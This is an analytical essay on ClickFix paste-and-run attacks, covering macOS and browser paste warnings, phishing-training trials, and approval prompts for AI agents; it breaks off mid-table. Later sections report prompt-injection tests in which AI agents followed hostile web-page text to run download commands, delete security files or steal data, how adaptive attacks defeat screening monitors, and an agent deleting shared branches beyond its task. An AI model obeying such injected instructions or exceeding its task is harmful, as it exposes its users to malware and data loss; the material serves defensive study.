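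The disagreement is partly about two different risks: the chance that a person will run a malicious command when they meet one, and the chance that they will run one in a given year. Suppose that one in every 1,000 installation pages is fake. A developer who installs 100 tools a year and catches 80% of the fakes would run a malicious installer about once in 50 years. An office worker who installs one tool a year and catches 20% would run one about once in 1,250 years. With these invented numbers, the developer is far better at judging the pages but still 25 times as likely to infect their computer in a given year.

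Trend Micro and Wardle could therefore both be right. A count of infected developers wouldn't settle the matter without a count of the fake commands they rejected.

The recorded cases are also a poor sample of skilled people. Attackers pursue developers and cryptocurrency founders because these people's computers give access to money or to other people's software, and will spend months on a single target. Few office workers will face a fake company with its own Slack workspace. If such a company fools experts and a simple fake CAPTCHA fools novices, the two results can't be compared, because the experts faced a much harder test.

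Skill probably helps most with the disk-cleaning command, because anyone who recognises curl can see that a download doesn't fit the task. It probably helps less with a fake installer, because the developer expects a download and has to remember or look up the right domain. A beginner can look it up too, by typing in the company's own address and finding the installation page from there.

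## What warnings, paste blocks and training assume about users

A beginner can look up a company's real installation page, but only if something first makes them doubt the page they are on. Apple, browser makers and employers have tried to raise that doubt just before the user pastes a command, or to block pasting altogether. Some of their defences still rely on the user to judge the command, while others work even if the user understands nothing. Each defence of the second kind covers only some attacks.

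### What sets off Apple's warning

In March 2026 Apple released macOS Tahoe 26.4, which added a Terminal warning headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked". MacRumors' *macOS 26.4 Introduces New Security Feature for Terminal Commands* (2026) reproduced the text. According to the warning, the user's Mac is unharmed, and scammers often encourage people to paste text into Terminal, usually through websites, chat agents, apps, files or phone calls. Users can click "Paste Anyway" to continue.

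Apple didn't explain at first what triggered the macOS Terminal warning. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* reported that some users had pasted text from the internet without seeing the warning. The warning doesn't mean that the Mac has examined the command and found something wrong, although its heading makes it sound that way.

Adam Codega, in *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, wrote up an early analysis. Terminal doesn't read the pasted text before showing the warning, so even "hello world" can set it off. Terminal finds out which app put the text on the clipboard and looks for that app on a list of 74, which includes browsers, email programs and messaging apps. The warning appears only when all of these conditions hold:

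1. The text came from an app on the list.
2. The user set up the Mac more than 24 hours ago.
3. The Mac shows no sign of belonging to a developer.
4. The user hasn't opened Terminal in the last 30 days.
5. The user has never clicked "Paste Anyway".

A Mac counts as a developer's if it has either a folder that Apple's programming tools create or any of more than 30 other programs, including VS Code, a popular code editor.

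Apple later confirmed most of this in *Terminal and script protections*, a technical description of the feature. Apple writes that the warning appears "regardless of the contents" and lists the first four conditions but not the fifth.

Apple's Terminal warning doesn't examine the pasted command, so obfuscation can't defeat it. Windows Terminal has a warning that, by contrast, appears when the text has more than one line. Someone who hasn't opened Terminal for a month and then pastes something from a browser is doing something unusual, whatever the text contains. But Apple's warning looks the same for a genuine repair as for an infostealer, so it can't help the user tell them apart.

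### Who sees it and who doesn't

The conditions exclude many people who can't read a command. Everyone in this table copies a command from Safari and pastes it into Terminal.

| Person | Warned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An office worker who has never opened Terminal | Yes | All five conditions hold |
| The same worker, on the day they set up a new Mac | No | The first 24 hours are exempt |
| A student who installed VS Code for one course | No | The Mac counts as a developer's |
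| A retired person who used Terminal last week to free up disk space | No | They opened Terminal within 30 days |
| Someone who clicked "Paste Anyway" for a genuine command in April | No | Their choice turned the warning off permanently |
| A programmer installing a new coding tool | No | The Mac has developer tools |

The exemptions spare people who would find the warning a nuisance, but they also treat having a code editor, or having opened Terminal once, as a sign that someone can protect themselves. A student with a code editor may have written a little Python but never seen a shell command, and a retired person who has opened Terminal once may have learned only that pasting commands works.

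The blogger Dr. Drang tested the warning with a command that downloaded a file from the internet and immediately ran it. *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), a collection of reactions to the feature, quotes Drang's report that no warning appeared and the command deleted a test folder. Drang wondered whether there was "any protection here at all". The warning probably did not appear because people who use Terminal regularly are exempt. That exemption would also cover many of the developers whom attackers target with fake installers.

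The 30-day condition may also mean that users who heed one warning don't get another if they try again within a month. According to Codega, clicking "Don't Paste" leaves the protection on, but opening Terminal restarts the 30-day clock. Suppose a victim clicks "Don't Paste", quits Terminal, and returns to the attackers' page that evening because the website still won't load. If Codega's account is right, they can paste the same command without seeing the warning again. Someone who opened Terminal but decided against pasting would also get no warning if they came back to paste that evening.

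### What Apple expects the user to know

MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reported that Apple published advice for ordinary users in June. Apple tells people in *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* not to paste a command "unless you're certain about what it does and where it came from".

Apple shows the warning only to people who don't use Terminal, so hardly any of them can meet the first of these requirements, which even specialists often can't meet. Most of these users would be better off taking the advice literally, which would mean never pasting anything.

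Apple then sets a lower standard, advising that people who are certain the command comes from a trusted source can click "Paste Anyway". Many victims would have met that standard. The person who followed the shared ChatGPT conversation about disk space presumably trusted ChatGPT, and people who met a fake check on a familiar website had reason to trust the site. Seeing "chat agents" in the warning might have made the ChatGPT user pause. But the warning's list of sources covers nearly every way of receiving a command, including the genuine ones, so it gives people little help in judging a particular command.

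Apple also blocks known malware without relying on the user's judgement. This protection covers pastes into any terminal program, including those from other companies. XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, follows the programs that a pasted command starts and checks the addresses they contact against a list of malicious sites. It can also stop programs that behave like known malware. The user then sees "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked". Apple advises users who see this alert not to paste the command, but they can report a website they think Apple has listed wrongly.

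This second protection may explain why two analyses appear to conflict. In *No Paste for You!*, Wardle (2026) examined XProtect on a test Mac and found that macOS sends it a message about each paste, containing the full text and the names of the source and destination apps. Codega's finding that Apple ignores the text was about the warning, whereas XProtect may need the text to block known malware. Apple hasn't explained how it uses the message. But Wardle's work shows that macOS has the text before the command runs, so Apple could tell the user, for example, which website the command will contact.

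Blocking known malware doesn't require the user to understand anything, but someone must first identify the malicious server or behaviour. A new domain isn't on any blocklist, and some attackers use hundreds of domains. Detection based on behaviour should be harder to avoid, because infostealers have to do much the same things whichever server they come from.

### Typing a phrase before pasting

Browser developers had already faced this problem with self-XSS, an older scam that uses the developer console. In 2014 Manish Goregaokar proposed a guard for Firefox in *Warn first time users on pasting code into the console*, and other developers argued over the wording.

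Goregaokar's draft had the title "Pasted code detected" and a button marked "I know what I'm doing". A reviewer, Joe Walker, objected that "we're not actually detecting anything", which would be a fair criticism of Apple's heading too. Walker wanted the word "scam" to appear as early as possible, for people who wouldn't read far. He also wanted to avoid "code" and other technical words that might mean nothing to a potential victim.

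Walker preferred having people type a phrase to having them click a button, reasoning that typing was "very annoying, but proves you've read it". Firefox's developers chose the phrase "allow pasting". They first planned to drop the requirement after someone used the console ten times, and later lowered the number to five.

Typing the phrase proves less than Walker hoped, because the user may have read only those two words or may have got them from the scammer. In the discussion of Goregaokar's *Change threshold for self-xss changes*, another developer, Andrea Giammarchi, pointed out that a scam page could tell people to type the phrase too. Goregaokar replied that the warning was clear and that nobody could blame Firefox if they blindly followed instructions after seeing it. This reply may settle who is at fault, but it doesn't show that the guard would protect the victim.

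Goregaokar argued that a general notice saying the tools are for developers wouldn't put people off, because the scams lead them to think they are doing something a developer would do. A similar notice probably wouldn't put off a ClickFix victim who has just read that the repair requires PowerShell.

In Mozilla's bug report *Console self XSS UI could be more visible*, a user complained that pasting didn't work in Firefox 117, having not noticed the scam warning. Once they found it, they typed the required phrase, pasted their text, and asked whether Mozilla could make the message more visible or move it into the settings. They may have had a good reason to paste, but they treated the safeguard as a fault to get past, and a scam page could easily encourage other people to do the same.

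Google turned on a similar guard by default in Chrome 120. Chrome doesn't show it to people with at least five entries in their console history, and typing "allow pasting" once turns it off permanently. Google's *How Chrome DevTools helps to defend against self-XSS attacks* argues that developers usually glance at code before running it, and that the extra effort makes everyone else more likely to read the warning. Google's release notes tell users to paste only code that they "understand and have reviewed", so Google, like Apple, is relying on the judgment of people it has identified as probably unable to judge the code.

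### Showing the command, or removing the box

Wardle's free Mac program BlockBlock does show the command. He added the feature in February 2026, shortly before Apple released its warning. When someone presses Command+V in one of several terminal programs, BlockBlock pauses the terminal, displays the clipboard's contents, and asks whether to allow the paste. Clicking "Block" also empties the clipboard.

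Showing the pasted text in the alert could help a person who can read commands but has copied something different from what they were shown, as happened with the fake Zoom repair. The alert would reveal the download hidden among the harmless lines. But Wardle intended the feature mainly for people who rarely or never use a terminal, and they would learn little from the text. The interruption probably matters more for them than the text does. Wardle argues that they seldom paste into a terminal, so they won't get used to dismissing the alert.

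BlockBlock doesn't detect pastes made with the right mouse button. Wardle accepted this gap because most of the known attacks tell people to use the keyboard. After a user allows one paste, the program allows further pastes in the same Terminal session so that repeated alerts don't tire the user. Wardle also suggests that security products for companies could automatically block commands that contain encoded text or send a download straight to a shell, but such a rule would also block many genuine installers.

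In March, Wardle wrote that the feature had proved its worth by detecting new attacks, including a previously unknown infostealer. That shows it can interrupt an uncatalogued attack. But BlockBlock responds to every keyboard paste, so it catches a new infostealer as easily as it catches harmless text. Detecting the infostealer also doesn't show whether the user would have clicked "Block".

Administrators can instead stop Windows+R from opening the Run dialog, which the attackers need. Krebs on Security's *ClickFix* (2025) explains that organisations can do this with Group Policy, a system for managing Windows computers centrally. A fake CAPTCHA that relies on those keys then stops working, even if the employee doesn't understand or notice anything.

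Readers of that article disagreed about how disruptive a milder change would be. One saw no compelling reason for the Run dialog to accept pasted text, and another replied that removing paste "would break my life". Removing the whole dialog from an accountant's computer is much easier to justify than removing it from an administrator's. Someone also has to apply the measure, and most home users have no administrator. Attackers can send employees to File Explorer or Windows Terminal instead.

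### The missing results

None of the companies or developers behind these defences appears to have published how many infections the defences prevent. Google has invited people who run websites with their own console warnings to help study the effect of such measures, but gives no result for Chrome's. Apple hasn't released how many people click "Don't Paste" and how many click "Paste Anyway".

A journalist tested the Mac warning for Tom's Guide's *I put Apple's new macOS ClickFix warnings to the test* and reported that it worked. This was a useful check that the warning appears, but someone who triggers it on purpose won't be fooled when it does. Chris (2026), in *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit*, reported a more realistic case on a German Apple news site. A fake HBO Max advertisement on Reddit led Mac users to a page with a malicious command, and Apple's protection blocked it. One success doesn't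 show how often the protection fails, since people whose Macs don't warn them have nothing to report.

9to5Mac's *Security Bite* reported that, within weeks of the warning's release, attackers were using routes it didn't cover, so they presumably expected the warning to protect some users.

To measure how well the warning works, Apple would need to look only at commands it later identified as malicious and see what share of the people warned about them pasted them anyway. Counting clicks on each button wouldn't be enough, because some people who click "Paste Anyway" have a legitimate command. Comparing infections before and after the update would be harder to interpret, because attackers were changing their methods at the same time.

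### A rule that needs no reading

Security trainers have a simpler defence against fake CAPTCHAs. Adaptive Security's *The Verification Step That Isn't One* states a general rule that no legitimate verification step requires a person to run a command, typed or pasted. The company, which sells training, included typing because some attackers have begun to evade clipboard monitoring by asking victims to type a few characters.

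The rule works equally well on a plain command and one with five layers of encoding. Following it also has almost no downside, because it wouldn't make people refuse any genuine verification step.

Following it does require people to notice that the page is asking for a command. The attackers' instructions often hide this, so a visitor may agree with the rule and never realise that it applies. An employer could instead teach people to close any website that asks them to press Windows+R or open Terminal. That version needs even less knowledge, but it goes out of date when attackers switch to a different window. Adaptive Security's version should last longer, though people have to work out for themselves that a line pasted into an address bar can be a command.

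The rule also covers only fake checks, so it doesn't help with fake installers or fake offers to fix a technical problem. UC Riverside's *Beware ClickFix Cybersecurity Attacks* (2026), an alert for the university's staff and students, warns about such offers too, and genuine repairs sometimes involve commands.

People who never need a terminal could follow a broader rule and refuse any command from a website, a chatbot or a caller. They would occasionally turn down good advice, but they could ask someone they know for help. Following this rule used to mean giving up very little. Howard Oakley, a Mac writer quoted in *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection*, argues that it now means giving up more. Search engines and AI assistants answer many questions about Macs with a command to paste, and Apple keeps hiding or moving the buttons and menus that people could use instead. Oakley describes the result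 as ordinary users "blindly entering magic spells in Terminal". Someone who has pasted several commands from a chatbot and seen them work is unlikely to keep to a rule against pasting the next one.

### Whether training changes what people do

A rule protects people only if they remember it when they need it. There are no published trials of ClickFix training, so the best evidence comes from large trials of training against phishing emails, and their results are mostly discouraging.

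Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed one of the best-designed trials of phishing training. UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, randomly divided at least 19,500 employees into five groups and sent them one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, using ten different emails. In four groups, employees who clicked the link in an email landed on a training page with either advice or an interactive exercise. Those in the control group saw an ordinary error page.

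Employees in the training groups had 9.5% lower odds of clicking than those in the control group, but their failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email made far more difference. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

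The hospital system also required everyone to take an annual security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed it and how often they clicked. Employees who had finished it within the past month did about as well as those who were overdue to repeat it.

The training probably had a small effect partly because people barely looked at it. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Employees who completed an interactive exercise afterwards had 19% lower odds of clicking than others offered that kind of training. Ho and colleagues think this was partly due to learning, because people who completed a static page showed no such improvement. But completing the exercise required answering every question, so the people who did may also have been unusually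 careful to begin with.

A second large trial found even less benefit from training. In *Anti-Phishing Training Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company to a lecture, a lecture with interactive exercises, or no training. Neither kind of training significantly changed how often people clicked on or reported an email. Employees clicked on 7% of the emails rated easy to detect and 15% of those rated hard, on a scale from the US standards institute NIST.

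Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies that made training compulsory for anyone who failed a simulation. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of the year. They suggest that compulsory training works where voluntary training doesn't, which is plausible given how quickly the hospital staff closed their training pages.

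However, Tóth and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison. Failure rates also ranged from zero to 36% depending on the email, so a change in the mix of emails could have moved the monthly average. Failures were rare, at 5.1% of emails, which weakens the researchers' claim that immediate feedback explains why about 70% of the employees who failed once never failed again. If every employee had received ten emails, had a 5.1% chance of failing each one, and learned nothing, about 78% of those who failed would have done so only once.

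*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated failures using records of 19,341 university employees and 17 simulated campaigns. People who clicked in one campaign clicked again in the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between employees. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page made a person between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time. They suggest that failing a test without any consequences may make some people bolder.

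The design of the training page seemed to matter. Pages that pointed out suspicious details in the email slightly increased repeat clicking, while pages with an explicit request to report such emails, or with "emotion or heuristic framing", could largely remove it. This mildly favors teaching people a short rule over teaching them to inspect commands. It isn't strong evidence, because each campaign had its own email and training page, which makes their effects hard to separate.

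All these trials concern phishing emails, and the results may not carry over to pasted commands. Employees click on links all day, so phishing training has to teach them to pick out a few bad links among many good ones. Most employees never need to run a command from a website and could safely refuse every one. That rule should be easier to learn, so training might work much better. It would still have to reach people like the hospital staff, who immediately closed between 37% and 51% of their training pages, depending on the type, so employers should put the rule in the first line.

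## AI agents that meet the same instructions

An AI agent that can use a browser and a terminal may come across paste-and-run instructions while working on something else. Most people can't understand the command, but a modern language model can usually explain it. If agents nearly always refused to run such commands, that would suggest that people fall for the attack mainly because they can't read them. It would take more than the ability to read a command to prevent the attack if agents ran them anyway.

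AI agents that meet ClickFix instructions have often followed them. The usual cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an AI system will read it and the system treats it as an instruction. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as input. Liao, Jones and colleagues explain in *RedTeamCUA* (2025) that models can't reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data. An agent can therefore obey a page without anything like a human victim's belief that the page is honest. Its mistakes can show which errors reading ability doesn't prevent, but they are poor evidence of what a person is thinking.

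### A demonstration on an older model

*AI ClickFix*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a test page that the blog's author presented at a workshop in May 2025. The agent tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, which operated a computer through its ordinary windows and buttons.

The page imitated the real attack, with a button for copying a command and instructions for pasting it into a terminal. Like the Spectrum command, this one downloaded a script and ran it immediately. The agent followed the steps and rarely refused. The author built several variations and reports that nearly all of them worked, but doesn't count the runs, so the demonstration doesn't establish a success rate.

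The few refusals almost disappeared when the author reworded the page so that it no longer resembled a test for humans. The author suspects that Anthropic had trained Claude to hand CAPTCHAs over to the user. If so, the agent had probably refused because of a rule about CAPTCHAs rather than because of the command, and the rule no longer applied when the pretext changed.

Like a human victim, the agent in this version may not have seen the command, because the page copied it to the clipboard without displaying it. Another variation displayed the command as ordinary text and asked the agent to type it into the terminal. That also worked "pretty well", and it is better evidence about comprehension because the agent had to read the command to type it.

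Guardio's *Scamlexity* reports a related trick called PromptFix. Guardio tested Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, on a fake CAPTCHA with hidden text describing it as one an AI could solve for its user. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a harmless file. The test didn't involve a command, so it mainly shows that a fake CAPTCHA can be adapted to an agent as easily as to a person.

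### Trying to do harm and succeeding

Liao and colleagues measured agents' behaviour more systematically. Their test system combines a Linux computer with copies of a web forum, a file-sharing site and a workplace chat site. The user asks for something ordinary, such as installing a program by following instructions posted online. The attacker can add text only where any user of the site could, such as in a forum comment. In that text, the attacker tells the agent that it must first do something harmful, such as deleting a security folder, to complete the task.

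The researchers combined nine ordinary tasks with 24 harmful goals and wrote each combination in four ways, for a total of 864 cases. They placed the agent directly on the page with the attacker's text and ran each case three times. They counted an attack as successful if a program found that the harm had occurred in at least one run. To measure the attempt rate, they used another AI model, GPT-4o, to judge from the record whether the agent had tried to cause the harm.

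| Agent | Tried the harmful action | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 74.4% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 64.4% | 42.9% |
| Operator, with its requests for permission always granted | 47.8% | 30.9% |
| Operator | 14.1% | 7.6% |

Operator was OpenAI's computer-using agent. The low figures in its last row assume that a person refuses whenever Operator asks about a harmful step.

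The attempt rate measures judgement better than the success rate, because an agent may attempt harm and fail only through clumsiness. GPT-4o tried to steal files in 88% of the theft cases on the forum but never succeeded, so counting only completed thefts would have made it look safe.

Half the cases gave the harmful step as code. The others described it in ordinary language, so the agent had to work out how to do it. An agent that works out how to delete a security folder and then deletes it almost certainly understands the command. Its mistake comes at the last of the four steps of judging a command, when it accepts that installing a program requires the deletion.

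Success rates also depended on where the text appeared. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet meant to alter or delete data succeeded 73% of the time in the chat program and 48% on the forum. The harmful goals were the same, so reading ability is unlikely to explain the difference. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment.

For a more realistic test, the researchers took 50 of the most successful attacks and made the agents find the page themselves. The attacks' success rate rose from 50% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% against Claude Opus 4.5, partly because the more capable agents got lost less often and finished more of what the attacker wanted. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, recognised the attack in 25 cases and carried it out in the other 25. Attacks on this model failed only when it recognised them, never because it got lost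 or left the job unfinished.

Attackers can also use methods on agents that work on people. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, put persuasive messages on copies of six popular websites and measured how often agents clicked through to an attacker's site. The agents did so 25% of the time on average, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Mentioning the user's task raised the rate by up to nearly six times, which resembles the advantage attackers get from showing people a fake CAPTCHA where they expect a real one.

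The effect of particular forms of human persuasion is less clear. Appeals to what other people do accounted for 18% of the successful attacks. If all seven kinds of appeal worked equally well, each would account for about 14%. Every message also included a technique designed for language models, so the study doesn't show that human persuasion would have worked on its own.

### What changed in 2026

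The best agents became much harder to hijack in 2026, at least when operating a computer through its windows and buttons. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document about the model's safety tests, gives far lower figures for September. Attackers who refined their text against the test cases succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts, one in each of two scenarios out of 14. February's percentages correspond to 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic probably used similar scenarios both times, though the attacks may have changed.

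The results for Fable 5.1 vary greatly with the kind of work and the skill of the attacker.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attacks that succeeded without screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a desktop | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Coding agents routinely run commands, so the last two rows are the most relevant to paste-and-run attacks. In February, VentureBeat reported that every attack on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed. The later results are a reason not to treat that record as immunity, because a better attacker can succeed.

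All the successful attacks behind the 56.87% figure came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1 itself. A filter meant to stop people from misusing Fable for hacking sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered directly led to a successful attack. The comparison is not quite fair to Opus 4.8, since the filter may have sent it the more dangerous attacks. Still, the filter probably made users more vulnerable to these attacks.

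Anthropic describes this test as highly permissive because the attacker practises on the same 40 scenarios used for scoring. Real attackers don't usually know exactly what an agent will be doing. But Guardio points out that scammers can use the same models as their victims and practise until a trick works. An attacker who prepares a page for a common request could therefore have some of the same advantages as Anthropic's test attacker.

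The improvement also varies among developers. The security company Gray Swan tests models on attacks collected in public competitions. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model resisted attacks typed directly into a chat but did worse when they came through tools and outside content, as a ClickFix page would.

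The tests become harder too. The Decoder reported in July that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of Gray Swan's cases after 15 attempts. In September, after Gray Swan had added newer attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic's models also keep changing. In November, the company announced Fable 5.1's successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

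Later models seem to have improved mainly at recognising that an instruction didn't come from the user. Better understanding of commands probably explains little of this progress. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an instruction on a web page to run a one-line download command, even though it could almost certainly have explained what the command did.

An AI agent that can understand a command may also run it without checking it. In ten informal runs reported in *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026), the agent often ran untrusted code after little or no inspection, but it refused in the two runs where it inspected the code carefully.

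### When the agent passes the command on

An agent can also endanger its user by recommending a malicious command without running it. Someone might ask an assistant why a program won't start. The assistant searches the web, opens a page that attackers wrote for people with that problem, and finds a command presented as the fix. It suggests the command in its answer. The user sees a recommendation from their own assistant and pastes the command into a terminal.

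Guardio demonstrated a similar chain with a phishing email. The researchers posed as an investment manager at Wells Fargo and emailed Comet from a new ProtonMail address. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and reached a real phishing page. It then prompted the user to log in and helped fill in the form. The user had no chance to notice the sender's address or question the link, and Guardio argues that Comet had effectively vouched for the page.

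That test involved a password and a single scripted email, so it doesn't show how often assistants would repeat a malicious command. It does show that when an agent reads the page for them, users lose the chance to notice warning signs such as a strange web address or an out-of-place logo. The advice also appears in the user's own conversation, whereas with the malicious shared chats, attackers had to bring people to a conversation they had staged.

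The attackers would also lose some of their tricks, such as silently filling the clipboard or relying on a narrow box to hide the beginning of the text. An assistant normally has to write the command in its answer, where the user can see all of it, and may add an accurate explanation. This could protect someone who knows what to look for, but a novice could easily give more weight to the assistant's apparent approval.

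A cautious agent could still expose its user to the attack. Developers often have agents stop at a CAPTCHA and ask the user to complete it. If the CAPTCHA is fake, the agent avoids following the attackers' instructions but passes them to the user, who may assume that the agent has already checked the site. An agent would do better to report that the page tells the user to run a command, which no real CAPTCHA does.

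A suspicious user can ask the assistant whether the command is safe, but the answer may not be independent, because the malicious page is still in the assistant's context and could influence this answer too. A new conversation that contains only the command avoids this problem. ChatGPT correctly warned about the fake Atlas guide, but one case is too little evidence to estimate how often it would be right.

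### Whether a second AI system would help

A second system can screen the pages an agent reads, the actions it proposes, or both. Anthropic's screening of what Fable 5.1 read cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate by about three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, down from 38 without screening. Such screening would help a good deal against a single attempt, but much less against an attacker who can keep trying.

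In the browsing test, Anthropic combined this screening with a system that checks proposed actions, and all 1,100 attacks failed. Those attacks came from earlier work against an older Claude model, and nobody had adapted them to the combined defence. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed agents ordinary-looking pop-ups, including fake checks that the user is human, whose buttons led to a malicious download, login page or permission request. With a defence that inspected screenshots, attacks on a browser agent succeeded 15.9% of the time. When the attackers could revise each page up to ten times using the defence's responses, the success rate rose to 80.6%.

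The same study tested DeAction, a guard that compares each proposed action with the user's request. Of the defences, this comes closest to what someone judging a command should do. For the browser agent, it reduced the attack success rate from 89.3% to 70.4%, but it also interrupted 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with false alarms. For an agent that worked from screenshots alone, it interrupted only five of 60 harmless runs, but adapted attacks still succeeded 88.3% of the time.

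Zhang and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, for both the agents and the guard. A leading model would probably judge the actions better, so these figures don't apply directly to commercial products. The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms is harder to avoid. When the researchers trained another detector on their attack pages, it stopped all the original attacks but also flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups shown to the browser agent.

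Liao and colleagues also got poor results from two older screening systems on their 50 difficult cases. The best version detected only 30% of the injected instructions.

These studies measure whether software can protect an agent, not whether an AI system can accurately explain a pasted command to a person. There appear to be no published accuracy figures for ClickFix commands. An AI system's explanation should still be useful for many of these commands. For example, it could tell someone at a fake CAPTCHA that the command downloads and runs a program, which is reason enough not to run it.

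An accurate explanation is less useful for an installer, because an explainer would describe the genuine Claude Code command and a fake one in much the same way unless it checked whether the address belongs to Anthropic. If it presents a guess about the program as fact, the user may stop looking for other warning signs and end up worse off than with no explanation.

Attackers could also target the AI explainer by rewriting their reassuring comments to persuade it that the command is safe. Software could remove the comments first and give the explainer only the rest of the command and the user's own account of what they are trying to do. The malicious page would then have less influence over the answer, although attackers could still hide messages in file names, web addresses and other parts of the command that software can't simply remove.

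## What the attacks imply for approving an agent's commands

Many agents ask their users before they run a command. The agent shows the action it proposes in an approval prompt and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. After seeing how readily some people paste commands from fake CAPTCHAs, it is natural to doubt that such approval is worth much. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

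1. Many people have run harmful commands that somebody put in front of them.
2. They did so because they couldn't judge the commands or didn't try.
3. An approval prompt asks its user for the same judgement.
4. Approval by such users is therefore weak protection.

The first premise is true but supports the argument less than it seems to. The argument holds only if ordinary users fail often, but the published infection counts would be consistent with a failure rate below 1%.

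The second premise is probably true of most victims, but it doesn't distinguish those whom an approval prompt would help from the rest. A prompt that displays the command would help someone who never noticed it on their clipboard, but it wouldn't much help someone who can't read PowerShell. Someone who trusted the page could do even worse with an agent, because they have better reasons to trust an agent they chose themselves.

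The third premise is the most doubtful, because approving an agent's command differs from obeying a fake CAPTCHA in several ways that affect how well people can judge the command.

### How the two situations differ

| | Paste-and-run attack | Agent's approval prompt | For the agent's user, this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task | Usually the attacker | The user | Safer |
| What the user can see | Often only part of the command, or none | Usually the command, but not always its effect | Safer, mainly for people who can read it |
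| Why the user trusts the source | It resembles a known brand or appears on a familiar site | It has usually been right before | Riskier when the agent is wrong |
| How often the request comes | Rarely | Often many times a day | Riskier |
| Whether the proposer is hostile | Yes | Seldom | Safer, though it is harder to stay alert |
| What a refusal costs | Usually a web page or a document | Progress on the user's own work | Riskier |

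A user who chose the task can compare the command with it. If they asked an agent to correct a spelling mistake and it tries to read their email, they can refuse without understanding the command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that many of them reason this way. Of the 107 who answered the permissions questions, 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task, and 64% said they checked unexpected requests more carefully. This is much like refusing a CAPTCHA that tries to install software. This comparison is less useful when the harmful command looks like part of the task, as it may when a web page has deceived the agent.

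The reason a command was proposed also matters. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker has injected instructions, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. An overeager agent doesn't pad a command with 139 spaces to hide it, but its mistakes can be hard to spot because they look like sensible work taken too far. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), and it set about deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

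For novices, the most important difference between fake CAPTCHAs and coding agents is how much they lose by refusing commands. The best rule against fake CAPTCHAs is to refuse every command from a website, which novices can do without losing much or having to judge any of the commands. But someone who refuses every command from a coding agent might as well not use one, so novices who use agents have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

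People who approve an agent's commands also have to do so repeatedly. One practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues that the constant requests for a click cancelled out the time the agent was meant to save. Such repetition doesn't explain why people fall for ClickFix, since a victim may never have been asked to open a terminal before.

### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company earlier reported a figure of 93%. It argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

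Users may well be judging commands badly, but a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so a perfect judge would also approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent asks each of three users to approve 1,000 commands, ten of which are harmful. All the numbers here are invented.

| User | Harmful commands refused, out of 10 | Harmless commands refused, out of 990 | Overall approval rate |
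|---|---|---|---|
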